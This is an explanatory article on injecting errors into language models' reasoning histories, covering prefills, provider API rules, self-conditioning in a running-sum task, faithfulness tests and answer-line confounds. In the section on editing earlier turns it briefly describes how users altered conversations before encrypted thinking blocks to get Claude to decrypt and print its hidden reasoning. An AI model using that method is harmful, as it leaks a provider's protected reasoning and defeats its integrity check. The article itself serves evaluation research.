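# Injecting errors into chain-of-thought histories: why sound counterfactual reasoning traces are hard to build

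## What an injected error is and what it is meant to test

Error injection is a method for studying how a language model uses its own earlier reasoning. An evaluator inserts a mistake into text presented in the model's context as its own past output, has the model continue from there, and compares the result with a run in which that text was correct. Researchers use the method to find out whether a model's written reasoning affects its answers, whether the model corrects mistakes, and whether one mistake makes the next more likely. If the two texts differ in anything besides the mistake, the evaluator cannot tell which difference changed the model's behaviour.

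### Reasoning, history and prefill

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It usually answers multi-step questions better if it writes out the steps first. These written steps are called its chain of thought, and one instance of them is called a trace. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, uses Pythagoras' theorem to get 13 cm, adds up the three sides and answers 30 cm.

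At first, people got such traces by adding a line like "think step by step" to the prompt. Thinking models don't need such a line because their developers have trained them to reason at length before answering, usually by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. A thinking model writes its reasoning in a separate section, often called a thinking block, before the answer. Depending on the provider, the user sees the whole block, a summary of it, or nothing.

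A model's only memory of a conversation is the text it receives, so the calling program normally resends the whole conversation with each new message. The history is the part of that text presented as the model's own earlier output, which consists of the answers from previous turns and any unfinished trace. Because the caller sends the history, the caller can also change it.

In a prefill, the caller writes the beginning of the model's next reply, and the model continues from the last word. In the example in DeepSeek's *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)*, the caller opens the reply with the first line of a Python code block, so the model is almost certain to write Python. An evaluator can use the same method to open the reply with bad arithmetic.

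### A running sum

The example throughout is a small task that Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to measure how long a model can keep carrying out a plan someone else made. The prompt contains a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the user names some of the words, and the model has to reply with the sum of the values of all words named so far.

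In their sample conversation, *alarm* is worth 88, *coach* −31, *doubt* −64 and *cable* −32. The user names *alarm* and *coach* in turn one, for a total of 57, then *doubt* and *cable* in turn two, which lowers the total by 96 to −39. To inject an error, an evaluator might replace the 57 in the history with 67 before the model answers turn two.

### Why inserted text can pass for the model's own

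A standard transformer, the design behind most current language models, has no direct way of detecting that it did not generate the inserted 67. At each position, the model computes an internal state only from the tokens up to that point. If the tokens are x₁ to xₜ, the state is some fixed function f(x₁, …, xₜ), and it determines the probabilities for the next token. When the model generates a number, the program draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and feeds it back in, exactly as it would feed in a number that a person had typed. The state after an inserted 67 is therefore the same, apart from rounding differences, as if the model had drawn 67 itself.

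Injected text can differ from text the model sampled in how probable it was under the model. Suppose the model gave 57 a probability of 99% and 67 a probability of 0.01%, and 67 was injected. That prediction is part of the model's state just before the number, and later computation can use it. The model could therefore detect that the number was improbable, but it could detect the same thing if it had sampled 67 itself. Text that the model would plausibly have written at that point is called on-policy, and other text is called off-policy.

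One exception that matters in practice is discarded thinking. A thinking model writes 57 with its reasoning in context, but some services delete that reasoning before the next turn, as Sinha and colleagues did with the thinking models they tested. The model's state after rereading the 57 therefore differs from its state when it wrote it. Because this happens to genuine and inserted answers alike, it does not reveal the insertion. Where a service keeps old reasoning, however, an inserted turn visibly differs from the genuine ones because it lacks a thinking block.

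The other exception is formatting that the caller never sees, which is added when a list of messages is converted into the model's input. DeepSeek's format for its V4 models, for example, flattens the whole conversation into one string, with a marker before each speaker's turn and another where thinking begins. An evaluator who builds that string by hand and leaves out a marker has changed the formatting as well as the number. The number can also introduce an unintended difference, because the same digits can sometimes be split into tokens in more than one way, and the model would normally produce only one of them.

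### Where the error can go

An evaluator can put the error in the answer of an earlier turn, in the thinking block, or at the start of the answer that the model is about to give. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine controls the whole string and can use all three places. Through a commercial interface it depends on the provider. Two current developer references, Anthropic's *Thinking* and DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API*, gave these rules in November 2026:

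| Place of the error | Claude models from 4.6 on | DeepSeek's current models |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in an earlier turn | Open, but the edit can invalidate later thinking blocks | Open |
| Thinking block | Closed | Open for the last message (beta) |
| Start of the answer | Closed | Open (beta) |

Anthropic stopped letting developers prefill the start of the answer in newer models fairly recently. In October 2025, its *Prefill Claude's response* still recommended prefilling as a powerful technique, though not with extended thinking. Models from before version 4.6, such as Claude Opus 4.5, still accept a prefill when thinking is off. Developers can't edit the thinking block either. They get at most a summary of the reasoning and an encrypted copy of the full text, and if they send the block back, it must be unaltered.

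Evaluators can still edit earlier answers, and Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* even provides for conversations in which another company's model wrote some of the turns. But newer Claude models check that everything before a thinking block is unchanged since the model produced that block. If an evaluator changes 57 to 67 in turn one, a thinking block from turn two fails the check, and the request returns an error unless the caller has chosen to let the interface drop the block. According to an Anthropic help-centre notice, also titled *Preserved thinking*, the check exists because users could edit the conversation before an encrypted block to get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning, which others could then use to train a competing model. The check covers every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1 and the 5.5 models, it covers only accounts opened since 31 August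 2026.

In a task without tools, like the running sum, an evaluator can avoid the check by sending no thinking blocks. The error-free history must then omit them too. Otherwise the two histories differ in whether they contain reasoning as well as in whether they contain an error.

According to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, the company's interface ignores the reasoning from an earlier turn unless the model called a tool in that turn. The running sum involves no tools, so an error written into the reasoning of turn one would never reach the model. An evaluator who did not know this would find that the error had no effect and might report that the model is robust.

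Some other services accept a prefill. Huawei Cloud (2026) documents prefilling for the models it hosts. LiteLLM is a library that gives many providers' models a common interface, and its manual, *Pre-fix Assistant Messages*, lists Mistral among the providers that support prefilling.

### Three questions, and why they need separate scores

With 67 in the history, the model could reply in turn two with −29, which is 67 minus 96. It could also reply with −39, the true total, because the dictionary and all the words named so far are still in the context and the model can recompute the total from them. Or it could give some other number, such as −31.

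An evaluator testing whether the answer depends on the history looks for −29, because a model that ignored the written total would answer −39 whatever number was there. Applied to a reasoning trace instead of a single total, the same test checks whether the written reasoning affects the answer or the model would have given that answer anyway.

If the test is for recovery instead, the evaluator hopes for −39 and may or may not care whether the model mentions that the earlier total was wrong.

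The remaining question is whether errors in the history make the model more likely to make new ones. For this purpose, −29 is a good reply, because the model correctly applied the next step to the total it was given. Sinha and colleagues similarly score their task by turn accuracy, which is the share of turns in which the model updates the previous total correctly, whether or not that total was right. The worrying reply is −31, because it contains a new mistake. If such replies become more common as the history fills up with errors, the model is self-conditioning, an effect that Sinha and colleagues reported for models that answer without thinking first.

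The same reply can pass one test and fail another. A reply of −39 is a full success as recovery but fails a literal reading of turn accuracy, because 67 minus 96 is not −39. If an experiment's only reported result is "accuracy after an injected error", readers can't tell which of these things it measured.

### The "adding mistakes" test

Error injection began as a test of whether a model's answer depends on its stated reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues used it to test whether that reasoning is post hoc, meaning that the model produces it when the conclusion is already settled. They collected 100 traces per question from a 175-billion-parameter assistant model, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions that ranged from primary-school science to algebra word problems. The traces were short, averaging four sentences.

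1. The assistant reasons its way through a question and answers it.
2. The researchers split the trace into sentences and choose one.
3. A second model, which has not had the assistant's later training, sees the question and that one sentence and writes a new version with a mistake in it.
4. The researchers put the faulty sentence in place of the original, keep everything before it and delete everything after it.
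5. The assistant writes the rest of the trace from that point and then gives its final answer.
6. The researchers check whether this answer matches the original one.

Lanham and colleagues give a worked example about the invented Huhulians, 30% of whom own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The right answer is 7.2%, which the original trace reaches. In the altered trace, the 24% becomes 20%. Continuing from there, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and picked 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues cite this as a case of the model choosing the option closest to its result, but 7.2% is closer to 6% than 4.67% is. The error did change the answer, but why the model chose 4.67% after reaching 6% remains unexplained.

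They summarized each set of questions with an area score that rises the more often a mistake changes the answer, wherever in the trace the mistake falls. The algebra problems (AQuA) scored highest at 0.52, followed by a set of logic questions (LogiQA) at 0.31. The easier of two sets of school science questions (ARC Easy) scored lowest at 0.07. One explanation they offer is that a model relies on its reasoning when it cannot answer well without it. Writing out the steps raised accuracy from 28% to 43% on the algebra problems, while accuracy on the easy science questions was 96% either way. The logic questions fit this explanation less well, because they had the second-highest score even though writing out the steps raised accuracy by only about one percentage point.

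The test established the basic procedure and showed convincingly that dependence on the trace varies a great deal from task to task, but it was a loosely controlled comparison. The researchers estimated that the second model produced a plausible mistake at least 80% of the time, so up to a fifth of the "mistakes" may not have been mistakes. The size of the edit also varied. In one of the sample edits that guided the second model, the original sentence has two people completing 32 and 12 laps an hour, a difference of 20. The faulty version has 30 and 10 laps and a difference of 15, so it changes three figures and adds a subtraction error. Because the assistant rewrote the rest of the trace with some randomness, some answers would have changed even without a mistake. The test had no arm that replaced the chosen sentence with a correct rewording. The nearest equivalent is a separate paraphrasing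 experiment in the same paper.

Nearly all the researchers worked at Anthropic and had direct access to the model. An outsider cannot repeat the test in this form on a current Claude model because step 5 requires a prefill.

### Two meanings of "faithful"

The word "faithful" has two largely unrelated senses in this literature. Following earlier work on explaining language models, Lanham and colleagues call reasoning faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Nobody can verify this by reading the text, because it depends on how the text relates to the model's computation. Lanham and colleagues say a key limitation of their work is that they had no independent view of the model's internal process.

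Barez and colleagues set four requirements for a faithful trace: the steps must matter to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the steps, the trace must leave out no critical cause, and the steps must be sound as reasoning. They are inconsistent about the last requirement. They say it is not strictly required, because a model can itself reason badly, but later call all four jointly necessary. The more lenient reading is more useful for error injection. Under that reading, a trace can be both wrong and faithful, as it would be if a model really did take 88 minus 31 to be 67 and wrote that down.

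Sinha and colleagues use "unfaithful" differently when they warn against an "unfaithful history", meaning one whose stated answer does not follow from the reasoning above it. An example is a trace that works out 88 − 31 = 57 and then gives the total as 67. Anyone can check for this without access to a model. "Contradictory history" is a clearer name for it.

A trace can agree with its answer and still misreport how the model got there. Barez and colleagues imagine a prompt containing a false hint that the three sides of a triangle add up to 32. The model copies the hint into its last step and answers 32 cm, so the trace matches the answer, but it never mentions that both came from the hint. The process sense of faithfulness doesn't apply to text that an evaluator has inserted, because the model didn't produce that text and so the text can't represent the model's computation accurately or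 inaccurately. Inserted text can only be consistent or contradictory. The process sense applies again once the model continues the reasoning itself.

### The ideal counterfactual

Let H be the correct history and H* the one with the error. An evaluator wants to measure the difference P(outcome | H) − P(outcome | H*), where the outcome is recovery, dependence or a correct next step, depending on the study. This difference measures the effect of the error only if H and H* are the same in every other respect. They must have the same words named by the user and the same format, length and markers, both include thinking or both omit it, and be about equally likely to have come from the model.

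With bare answers and a single turn of history, the running sum comes close to this, since only one number changes, from 57 to 67. A second turn complicates this because its entry can be either −29, which follows from the wrong total, or −39, which is the true total but doesn't follow from the wrong one before it. The evaluator has to decide which of these histories contains one error and which contains two.

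When the history includes written reasoning, the experimenter must also choose which mistake produces the wrong total. A trace can reach 67 without contradicting itself either by misreading *alarm* as 98 or by miscalculating 88 − 31, and these are different errors. Careful editing cannot make the history with the error as probable as the correct one. A model that nearly always gets 88 − 31 right would very rarely have written 67, so the error itself makes the history less likely, and this effect grows as the model gets better at the task.

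## Setting the error rate when the history holds only answers

The running sum suits error injection because a turn of history can be a single number. Sinha and colleagues used this property in the experiment that introduced self-conditioning. They wrote the model's past answers themselves, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured how well the model handled turn 100.

### Why the history came under suspicion

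The full dictionary holds 100 words. The researchers drew new values for every run and picked the words for each turn at random, with repeats. The conversation with *alarm* and *coach* uses two words per turn, but the main experiment uses only one, so each turn takes one lookup and one addition. The researchers instructed the models to reply with only the total. They ran models from two open-weight families, Qwen3 (4 to 32 billion parameters) and Gemma3 (4 to 27 billion), 100 times each. They ran larger models 20 to 50 times because of the cost.

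The models first ran on their own answers. All but the two smallest got turn one right almost every time, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs. A small, constant error rate would not make so many runs fail this early. If a model gets each turn right with probability p, it completes t turns without a mistake with probability pᵗ, and half the runs have failed by turn ln 0.5 / ln p. For p = 99%, that is turn 69. For half the runs to fail by turn 15, accuracy has to average about 95.5% per turn. Turn accuracy did fall as the runs went on.

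The model's accuracy could have fallen because the context was getting longer or because it contained more and more of the model's own mistakes. Both increase together in an ordinary run, so observing ordinary runs can't separate their effects.

### Separating errors from length

Let A(t, r) be the turn accuracy at turn t when a share r of the earlier answers is wrong. The decline between turn 1 and turn 100 then splits into two parts:

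A(1) − A(100, r) = [A(1) − A(100, 0)] + [A(100, 0) − A(100, r)]

The first bracket compares an empty history with a long, fully correct one, which Sinha and colleagues call "healed", so it measures the accuracy lost to length. The second compares two histories with the same number of turns and the same format, so it measures the accuracy lost to errors in the history. A reply without a valid number in its answer tags also counts as a mistake, but the inserted answers are well formed at every error rate, so badly formatted replies are unlikely to explain a difference between rates.

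Both the length of the history and the errors in it lowered accuracy. With a healed history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting value but improved steadily with model size. Three models with over 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were close to perfect, so length alone barely affected them. But their accuracy, like that of the smaller models, fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose.

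The paper states in its main text that scale does not reduce self-conditioning, and in a figure caption that scale increases it. The first claim is safer. A model that scores nearly 100% on a healed history can lose more percentage points than one whose accuracy has already fallen because of length, so a larger drop does not necessarily mean greater sensitivity to errors.

They suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same ability as learning from examples in a prompt. A model trained to produce the most likely continuation learns the task from the worked examples, and it may learn how accurate to be from its own earlier answers in the same way. Larger models are better at this kind of learning, which would explain why increasing model size does not reduce self-conditioning.

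The paper does not specify how far off the wrong totals were or whether later totals built on them. The meaning of "error rate" depends on these details, so two studies could both report a 25% error rate and have given their models quite different histories. When a wrong total is followed by the true one, the update to the wrong total and the update back are both bad. If an evaluator inserts isolated errors independently at rate r, the share of bad updates is therefore 1 − (1 − r)², which is 44% at r = 25% and 75% at r = 50%. If each wrong total carries forward instead, a few bad updates are enough to make almost every later total wrong.

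### Which reply counts as correct

After the inserted 67, turn accuracy as defined accepts −29 and rejects the true total, −39.

This creates a possible problem at turn 100. A model that ignores the history and always reports the true total would fail whenever the total for turn 99 is wrong, so its accuracy under the definition would be about 1 − r. A plot of accuracy against the error rate would therefore show the same decline for perfect recovery as for self-conditioning.

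For models that answer without reasoning first, other results in the same paper mostly rule this out. To recover the true total at turn 100 from scratch, a model must add 100 values at once. Without written steps, the smaller models could not reliably handle even two words in a turn, and DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not get past six. A large model might still find the last correct total and add the values of the few words named since. Sinha and colleagues could have checked this by counting how many "wrong" replies equaled the true total, but they do not report such a count.

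### Thinking models

By contrast, the Qwen3 thinking models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed level across error rates, even when all the earlier answers were wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to get the task right instead of continuing the text. Or the models may have been less exposed to their past, because the set-up deleted the thinking from earlier turns and each turn began with fresh reasoning. The experiment does not separate these explanations, because every thinking model in it had been trained with reinforcement learning and had its earlier thinking deleted.

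The researchers also read the models' thinking and observed that it did not refer to the answers in earlier turns. This is hard to reconcile with the metric. If every earlier total is wrong and the model uses none of them, it has to add up all the values itself, and it arrives at the true total. The metric counts the true total as a mistake, so accuracy should have dropped to nearly zero.

Either the models did take the last total from the history, or the scoring in this experiment accepted the true total. In both cases the errors in the history did not cause new ones. But in the first case the models carried the wrong total forward, and in the second they recovered the true one, which is a different ability. The scoring matters for the other models too. If it accepted only the true total throughout, a model that added correctly to a wrong total would have been marked wrong, and some of the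 measured self-conditioning would just be old errors carried forward. The written definition excludes this, but the result for thinking models is a reason to check that the scoring code matches the definition.

### Two attempted fixes

Sinha and colleagues tried telling models to check their previous total at the start of each turn, recalculate the whole sum if necessary, and only then add the new word. Gemma3 models that reasoned step by step did better in the early turns, but the checking used so many tokens that they filled their context windows (the maximum amount of text a model can take in, including what it is writing) sooner, and their performance then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved. They often overthought the check and made arithmetic mistakes while recalculating. Turn accuracy is a poor measure of this fix because it counts a successful correction as a failure.

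They also tried a sliding window, which shows the model only its most recent turns. Gemma3 12B did better with shorter windows. This works for a running sum because the last total contains everything the model needs from the past. The researchers take the improvement as evidence that hiding old errors helps, but a short window also shortens the history, and length alone already reduced accuracy somewhat in models of this size. Running the same windows over a healed history would have shown how much of the gain came from hiding errors and how much from shortening the history.

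### What later experiments add

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) scored each part of a step separately. For each of 400 records in a ledger, the model has to give a running count, copy a code, add two numbers, repeat a random token, and flag the code if it has appeared before. Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, did 20 runs on each of two machines, always with its own answers in the history.

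The count was never wrong in 8,000 steps on either machine. On one machine, errors in recognizing repeated codes rose from 0.0019 per step in the first half to 0.011 in the second, and the figures for the other machine were nearly the same. A single score per turn would have combined these two results.

To test whether the count depends on the history, Serval then changed one past count to 10 more than its true value. After 16 to 20 steps, the count was still 10 too high in all 20 runs. When a reminder of the true count preceded every later message, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps. The count therefore clearly depends on the history, and no run recovered without reminders. The runs without reminders carried a single wrong entry forward, which is not self-conditioning. They would still have scored well on turn accuracy, because adding one to a wrong count is a correct update.

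The same model family counts flawlessly but fails at the running sum within a few dozen turns. Serval attributes the difference to the tasks, because adding one is much easier than looking up a number and adding two digits. Results from Sinha and colleagues fit this explanation. Their models did lookups alone and additions alone almost perfectly over many turns, but got slowly worse when given each number directly and asked to keep a running total. When the models also had to look up each number, they got worse much faster. Keeping a total seems to be hard mainly when the model has to do something else at the same time.

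Self-conditioning might have caused the late rise in recognition errors. To check, Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind in the run. The error rate still rose after step 200, from 3 in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385 on one machine and from 2 in 2,612 to 5 in 414 on the other. Past mistakes can't explain this rise. But five late errors per machine is weak evidence, and the task itself gets harder, because the longest gaps between a code and its repeat can only occur late in a run. The finding adds a second source of late errors and is not evidence against self-conditioning.

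In Serval, the count failed in all 20 runs on both machines when a block of irrelevant prose and made-up codes came before each message. An accurate list of the codes seen so far, meant to help, had the same effect. Neither addition contained an error, so a flawed history that is also longer than its control or laid out differently may cause mistakes that have nothing to do with the flaw.

Errors carry over differently when a model gets several attempts at the same question, because it can copy an earlier wrong answer. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by 10 to 42% after one earlier mistake in the context and by 24 to 62% after five. On a set of difficult science questions, more than three-quarters of the wrong choices by seven open-weight models repeated a wrong answer already in the context. Copying can't account for much in the running sum, where the correct reply changes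 nearly every turn and an old total is rarely close, so only the running sum shows that earlier errors also make new ones more likely.

*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) describes a more basic limit. The running sum exists only in the conversation, so correcting the written total removes the error entirely. But if an agent has wrongly deleted a file, an evaluator can correct the record of what it did without bringing the file back, and the cleaned-up history is then false.

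Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in agents by searching annotated failures from three benchmarks for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They judged that about 48% of the failures in ALFWorld (household tasks), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 20% in GAIA (general assistant tasks) resembled self-conditioning. Without a healed history for comparison, though, an agent that repeats itself because of its errors looks the same as one that cannot do the task.

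### Why prompted reasoning breaks the design

To test whether reasoning before each answer would protect ordinary models as thinking did, Sinha and colleagues added the line "Think step by step before answering" to the prompt, along with worked examples that included reasoning. After a few turns, the models stopped reasoning and copied the format of their history, which contained only answers. The researchers saw this in the Gemma3 models even under explicit instructions to reason.

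An answers-only history therefore stops the model from reasoning, which is the behaviour the evaluator wants to study. To keep the model reasoning, the evaluator must include a trace in every earlier turn, which means supplying 99 traces instead of 99 numbers. Thinking models avoid the problem because their training makes them think even when the earlier turns contain no traces.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that this makes the experiment "practically infeasible", because the traces would soon fill the context window of even the most capable models. Serval's ledger, whose replies are longer than a bare total, took about 5,860 tokens by step 100, so 6,000 is a generous allowance for everything except the traces. If each trace takes L tokens, turn 100 needs about 6,000 + 100L tokens, including the model's own new trace. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists a limit of one million tokens for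 most of the company's 2026 models and 200,000 for older ones such as Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Length of each trace (tokens) | Total at turn 100 | Fits in 200,000? | Fits in 1,000,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (one lookup and one addition, tersely) | 11,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 200 | 26,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 1,000 | 106,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 10,000 (the paper's cap per turn for prompted reasoning) | 1,006,000 | No | Just too long |
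| 32,000 (the paper's cap per turn for thinking models) | 3,206,000 | No | No |

With one word per turn, each trace only needs to show a lookup and an addition, which takes a line or two. A history with traces that short fits easily in the context window of a 2026 model, and traces of up to about 1,900 tokens fit even in older 200,000-token windows. The price isn't prohibitive either, because the evaluator writes the history in advance and each run takes a single request. With 1,000-token traces, 100 runs at each of five error rates come to about 53 million tokens. The claim of infeasibility was too strong even in 2025, since the same appendix reports a trial on Gemma3 models with traces written by a program.

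The worry had some basis, since Gemma3 12B did fill its context window when it had to reason about ten words per turn. The last two rows of the table show what would happen with the long traces that thinking models can write. Even when the traces fit, accuracy and recall get worse as the context grows, as Anthropic warns developers. Long traces therefore increase the first bracket of the equation, the accuracy lost to length, and a model that already struggles with a healed history has less accuracy left to lose from the errors.

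### Thinking that stays in the history

The flat result for Qwen3 came from models that lost their thinking after each turn. That was normal for thinking models in 2025, but many newer ones keep it. Fireworks AI's *Thinking history*, a guide for developers who train open-weight models on the company's platform, lists how each model family handles reasoning from before the user's latest message:

| Model | Reasoning from earlier user turns |
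|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, Kimi K2.5 | Always removes it |
| GLM 5.1 and 5.2 | Removes it by default, can keep it |
| Qwen 3.6, Kimi K2.6 | Can do either |
| GLM 5.3, Qwen 3.8 27B | Keeps it by default, can remove it |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | Always keeps it |
| DeepSeek V4 | Keeps it only if the conversation declares tools |

The closed models have moved the same way. Anthropic keeps earlier thinking by default from Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 onwards, and now does so for its newest small model, Haiku 5.5. OpenAI has a setting that carries the reasoning from all earlier turns into the next one, for models that support it. Google's Gemini 3 models return an encrypted record of their reasoning. According to Google Cloud's *Thought signatures*, developers should send this record back so that the model keeps its full context.

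The absence of old thinking, one of the two explanations for the flat line, no longer applies to these models in normal use. They may still resist self-conditioning if the training was responsible, but the Qwen3 experiment can't show whether it was. An evaluator could test this directly on an open-weight model that allows both modes, such as Qwen 3.6, by giving it the same wrong totals with and without the earlier thinking and comparing the slopes.

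Editing only the answers also changes more than it used to. According to Google Cloud, when a user changes an earlier turn, Gemini drops the mismatched thoughts from the model's context and processes the request without returning an error. An evaluator who compares the edited conversation with an untouched one has then both changed a number and deleted some reasoning, possibly without noticing. On an open-weight model, the evaluator can keep the reasoning, but it will contradict the edited answer.

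## Changing the answer and leaving the reasoning correct

When the history includes reasoning, the simplest way to inject an error is to change the number in an earlier answer and leave the trace above it unchanged. This makes the history contradictory, because a correct derivation is followed by a wrong answer.

Suppose the trace in turn one of the running sum computes 88 − 31 = 57, and the evaluator changes the stated total to 61. The user then names *doubt* and *cable*, which together lower the total by 96. A model that starts from the total in the trace outputs −39, and a model that starts from the stated total outputs −35. Both subtract correctly from a total that appears in the history.

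### Two defensible replies

Turn accuracy measures whether each update is correct given the previous total, but this history has two previous totals, one in the reasoning and one in the answer. The evaluator has to pick one or accept both.

The reply −39 is also harder to interpret than it was with bare answers, because the model can now copy the true total, 57, from the trace instead of adding up the values again. An evaluator could distinguish copying from recalculating by putting a third number in the trace, but the reasoning would then no longer be correct. If the trace ends with 67 and the stated answer is 61, then −29 comes from the trace, −35 from the answer and −39 from a fresh calculation.

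In a multi-turn history, an altered answer contradicts both its own trace and the next one, unless the evaluator rewrites the next trace as well. The original trace for turn two, for example, starts from 57, but the answer just before it is now 61.

Sinha and colleagues rejected this kind of edit for their self-conditioning experiment. They argued that it tests how a model resolves an inconsistency rather than how reliably it executes the task, and that the model might also learn to distrust its reasoning. If every wrong answer contradicts its trace, the error rate r is also the contradiction rate, so varying r cannot separate the effect of wrong answers from the effect of contradictions. The objection is sound, but how much it matters depends on what models do with such a history, which can't be determined by argument alone.

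### Which number models follow

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, tested this on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems whose worked solutions end with a line such as "The answer is 24". The model had to give the final answer to a problem under three conditions. In the first, it saw the problem and the intact solution. In the second, the steps were the same but the last line gave a wrong number, usually close to the right one. In the third, it saw only the problem.

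Qwen 2.5-3B answered 97% of 500 problems correctly with the intact solution and 6% with no solution, so it clearly needed the solution. With the wrong last line it got 28% right, and in 63% of cases it gave the wrong number from that line. The other models varied widely:

| Model | Problems | Correct, intact solution | Correct, wrong last line | Followed the wrong line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 500 | 97% | 28% | 63% |
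| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 200 | 33% | 0% | 47% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 200 | 99% | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 500 | 100% | 2% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 100 | 99% | 2% | 98% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 100% | 27% | 73% |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 100 | 100% | 93% | 6% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 100 | 85% | 39% | 30% |
| Qwen3-14B | 200 | 100% | 52% | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 100 | 96% | 94% | 1% |

Garcia concludes that models of 3 to 7 billion parameters mostly follow the stated answer and that this tendency weakens as models get larger. The first claim is well supported, although Phi-3-mini followed the wrong answer in slightly less than half of cases and often failed even when the solution was intact.

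The trend with size is less certain. The 100% for Qwen 2.5-7B comes from a version of the test with a more strongly worded wrong line. It also counts replies that gave the wrong number with its sign flipped, and without those the figure is 30%. On the set used for the 32B model, the 7B model followed the wrong line 59% of the time. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, the rate therefore falls from 59% at 7B to 6% at 14B and 1% at 32B, which is still a large drop. But size alone can't explain why the three 14B models range from 6% to 48%, with the newest, Qwen3-14B, the highest. Even on the strongly worded version, Qwen 2.5-14B followed the wrong line only 17.5% of the time.

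Training also affects how often a model follows the wrong line. The base version of Qwen 2.5-7B, which has had no training to follow instructions, followed it in 90% of cases, against 59% for the instruction-tuned version on the same problems, so instruction tuning did not create the tendency. The DeepSeek model in the table, which was trained on reasoning traces written by a much larger thinking model, followed the wrong line in 98% of cases on those problems.

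### Do the steps count at all?

Garcia also combined correct and corrupted steps with correct and wrong last lines. These are the shares of correct answers, from 300 problems per combination for the smaller model and 150 for the larger:

| Steps | Last line | Qwen 2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Corrupted | Correct | 95% | 99% |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 35% |
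| Corrupted | Wrong | 2% | 5% |

When the last line is correct, the quality of the steps changes accuracy by only one to five percentage points, which supports Garcia's conclusion that the answer line dominates. When the last line is wrong, correct steps raise accuracy by 38 points in the smaller model and 31 in the larger, so the models do use the steps when the history contradicts itself.

The position of the wrong answer also matters. When Garcia moved it from the last step to a header above the problem, Qwen 2.5-7B followed it in 2% of cases, down from 59%. In a running-sum history, the altered total comes right before the user's next message, where it is likely to influence the model.

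At least for Qwen 2.5-3B, a small model, writing the reasoning itself (on-policy) gave no protection against a wrong last line. Garcia had the model solve 300 problems, kept the 147 correct solutions, and gave each a wrong last line. The model followed that line in 69% of cases, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 63% for supplied solutions that someone else wrote.

### The answer line as a confound

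These results also affect experiments that corrupt the reasoning itself. Garcia corrupted the last third of each solution, including the answer line, by adding one to numbers and swapping operations such as plus and minus. Accuracy for Qwen 2.5-3B fell from 97% to 21%. With the answer line removed, the same corruption lowered accuracy only from 96% to 92%, so the larger drop is not good evidence that the model depends heavily on the last reasoning steps.

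The first pair of figures comes from 100 problems and the second from 300, but the difference is far too large for sampling error to explain. The shortness of the solutions is a more serious complication. Some are only four steps long, so the last third may contain little besides the answer line, and removing that line also removes much of what there was to corrupt. The result shows that the answer line caused most of the original drop, but it is weaker evidence that the final calculations don't matter.

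Removing a line also has side effects, even when the replacement contains no mathematical error. When Garcia replaced the answer line with a sentence about verifying the computation, Qwen 2.5-7B returned numbers with the wrong sign on 94 of 100 problems. A more neutral sentence raised accuracy from 6% to 27%, still well below the 61% with the answer line.

*Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) describes a similar dependence on stated answers. Masking the answer inside a reasoning chain lowered average accuracy from 77% to 58%, even though the rest of the chain was intact. Accuracy was 28% when the models were given neither an answer nor reasoning.

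### Garcia's three controls

Garcia proposes three checks before anyone interprets a corruption experiment.

1. **Question-only control.** Run the model without the reasoning, and go on only if accuracy is significantly lower than with it.
2. **Format characterization.** Record where the reasoning states the final answer, and treat a fixed position as a possible confound.
3. **All-position sweep.** Corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately, and report all three results.

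The question-only control is the most useful for a contradictory history. Qwen 2.5-32B could solve 30% of the problems without seeing a solution, so it might have avoided the wrong answers by ignoring the solutions. Garcia therefore looked at the 70 problems it could not solve alone. When the solutions to these problems ended with a wrong last line, the model still got 93% right and followed that line only once, so it must have used the steps.

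In the running sum, the equivalent control is to keep the dictionary and all the user's messages but remove the model's earlier replies. A thinking model can easily recompute the total in turn two, so it would pass this control, and we couldn't tell from a reply of −39 whether it had read the trace. By turn 100, a model that must answer without reasoning would fail the control, so a correct total would be evidence that it had read the trace.

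For the format check, an evaluator should count every place where a total appears. If a trace ends with "the new total is 57" and is followed by an answer of 61, the trace already states the correct answer in its last line. A model that replies −39 may have copied the total from that line without using the calculation above it.

Garcia applies this criticism to Lanham and colleagues' "adding mistakes" test and reports a replication in which the conclusion about the last steps no longer holds once the answer line is removed. But Garcia corrupts steps in place and keeps everything after them. In the original test, the model rewrote everything after the mistake, so no old answer line remained to contradict the altered step. The confound is real for studies that edit in place, but the replication does not show that it affected the original test.

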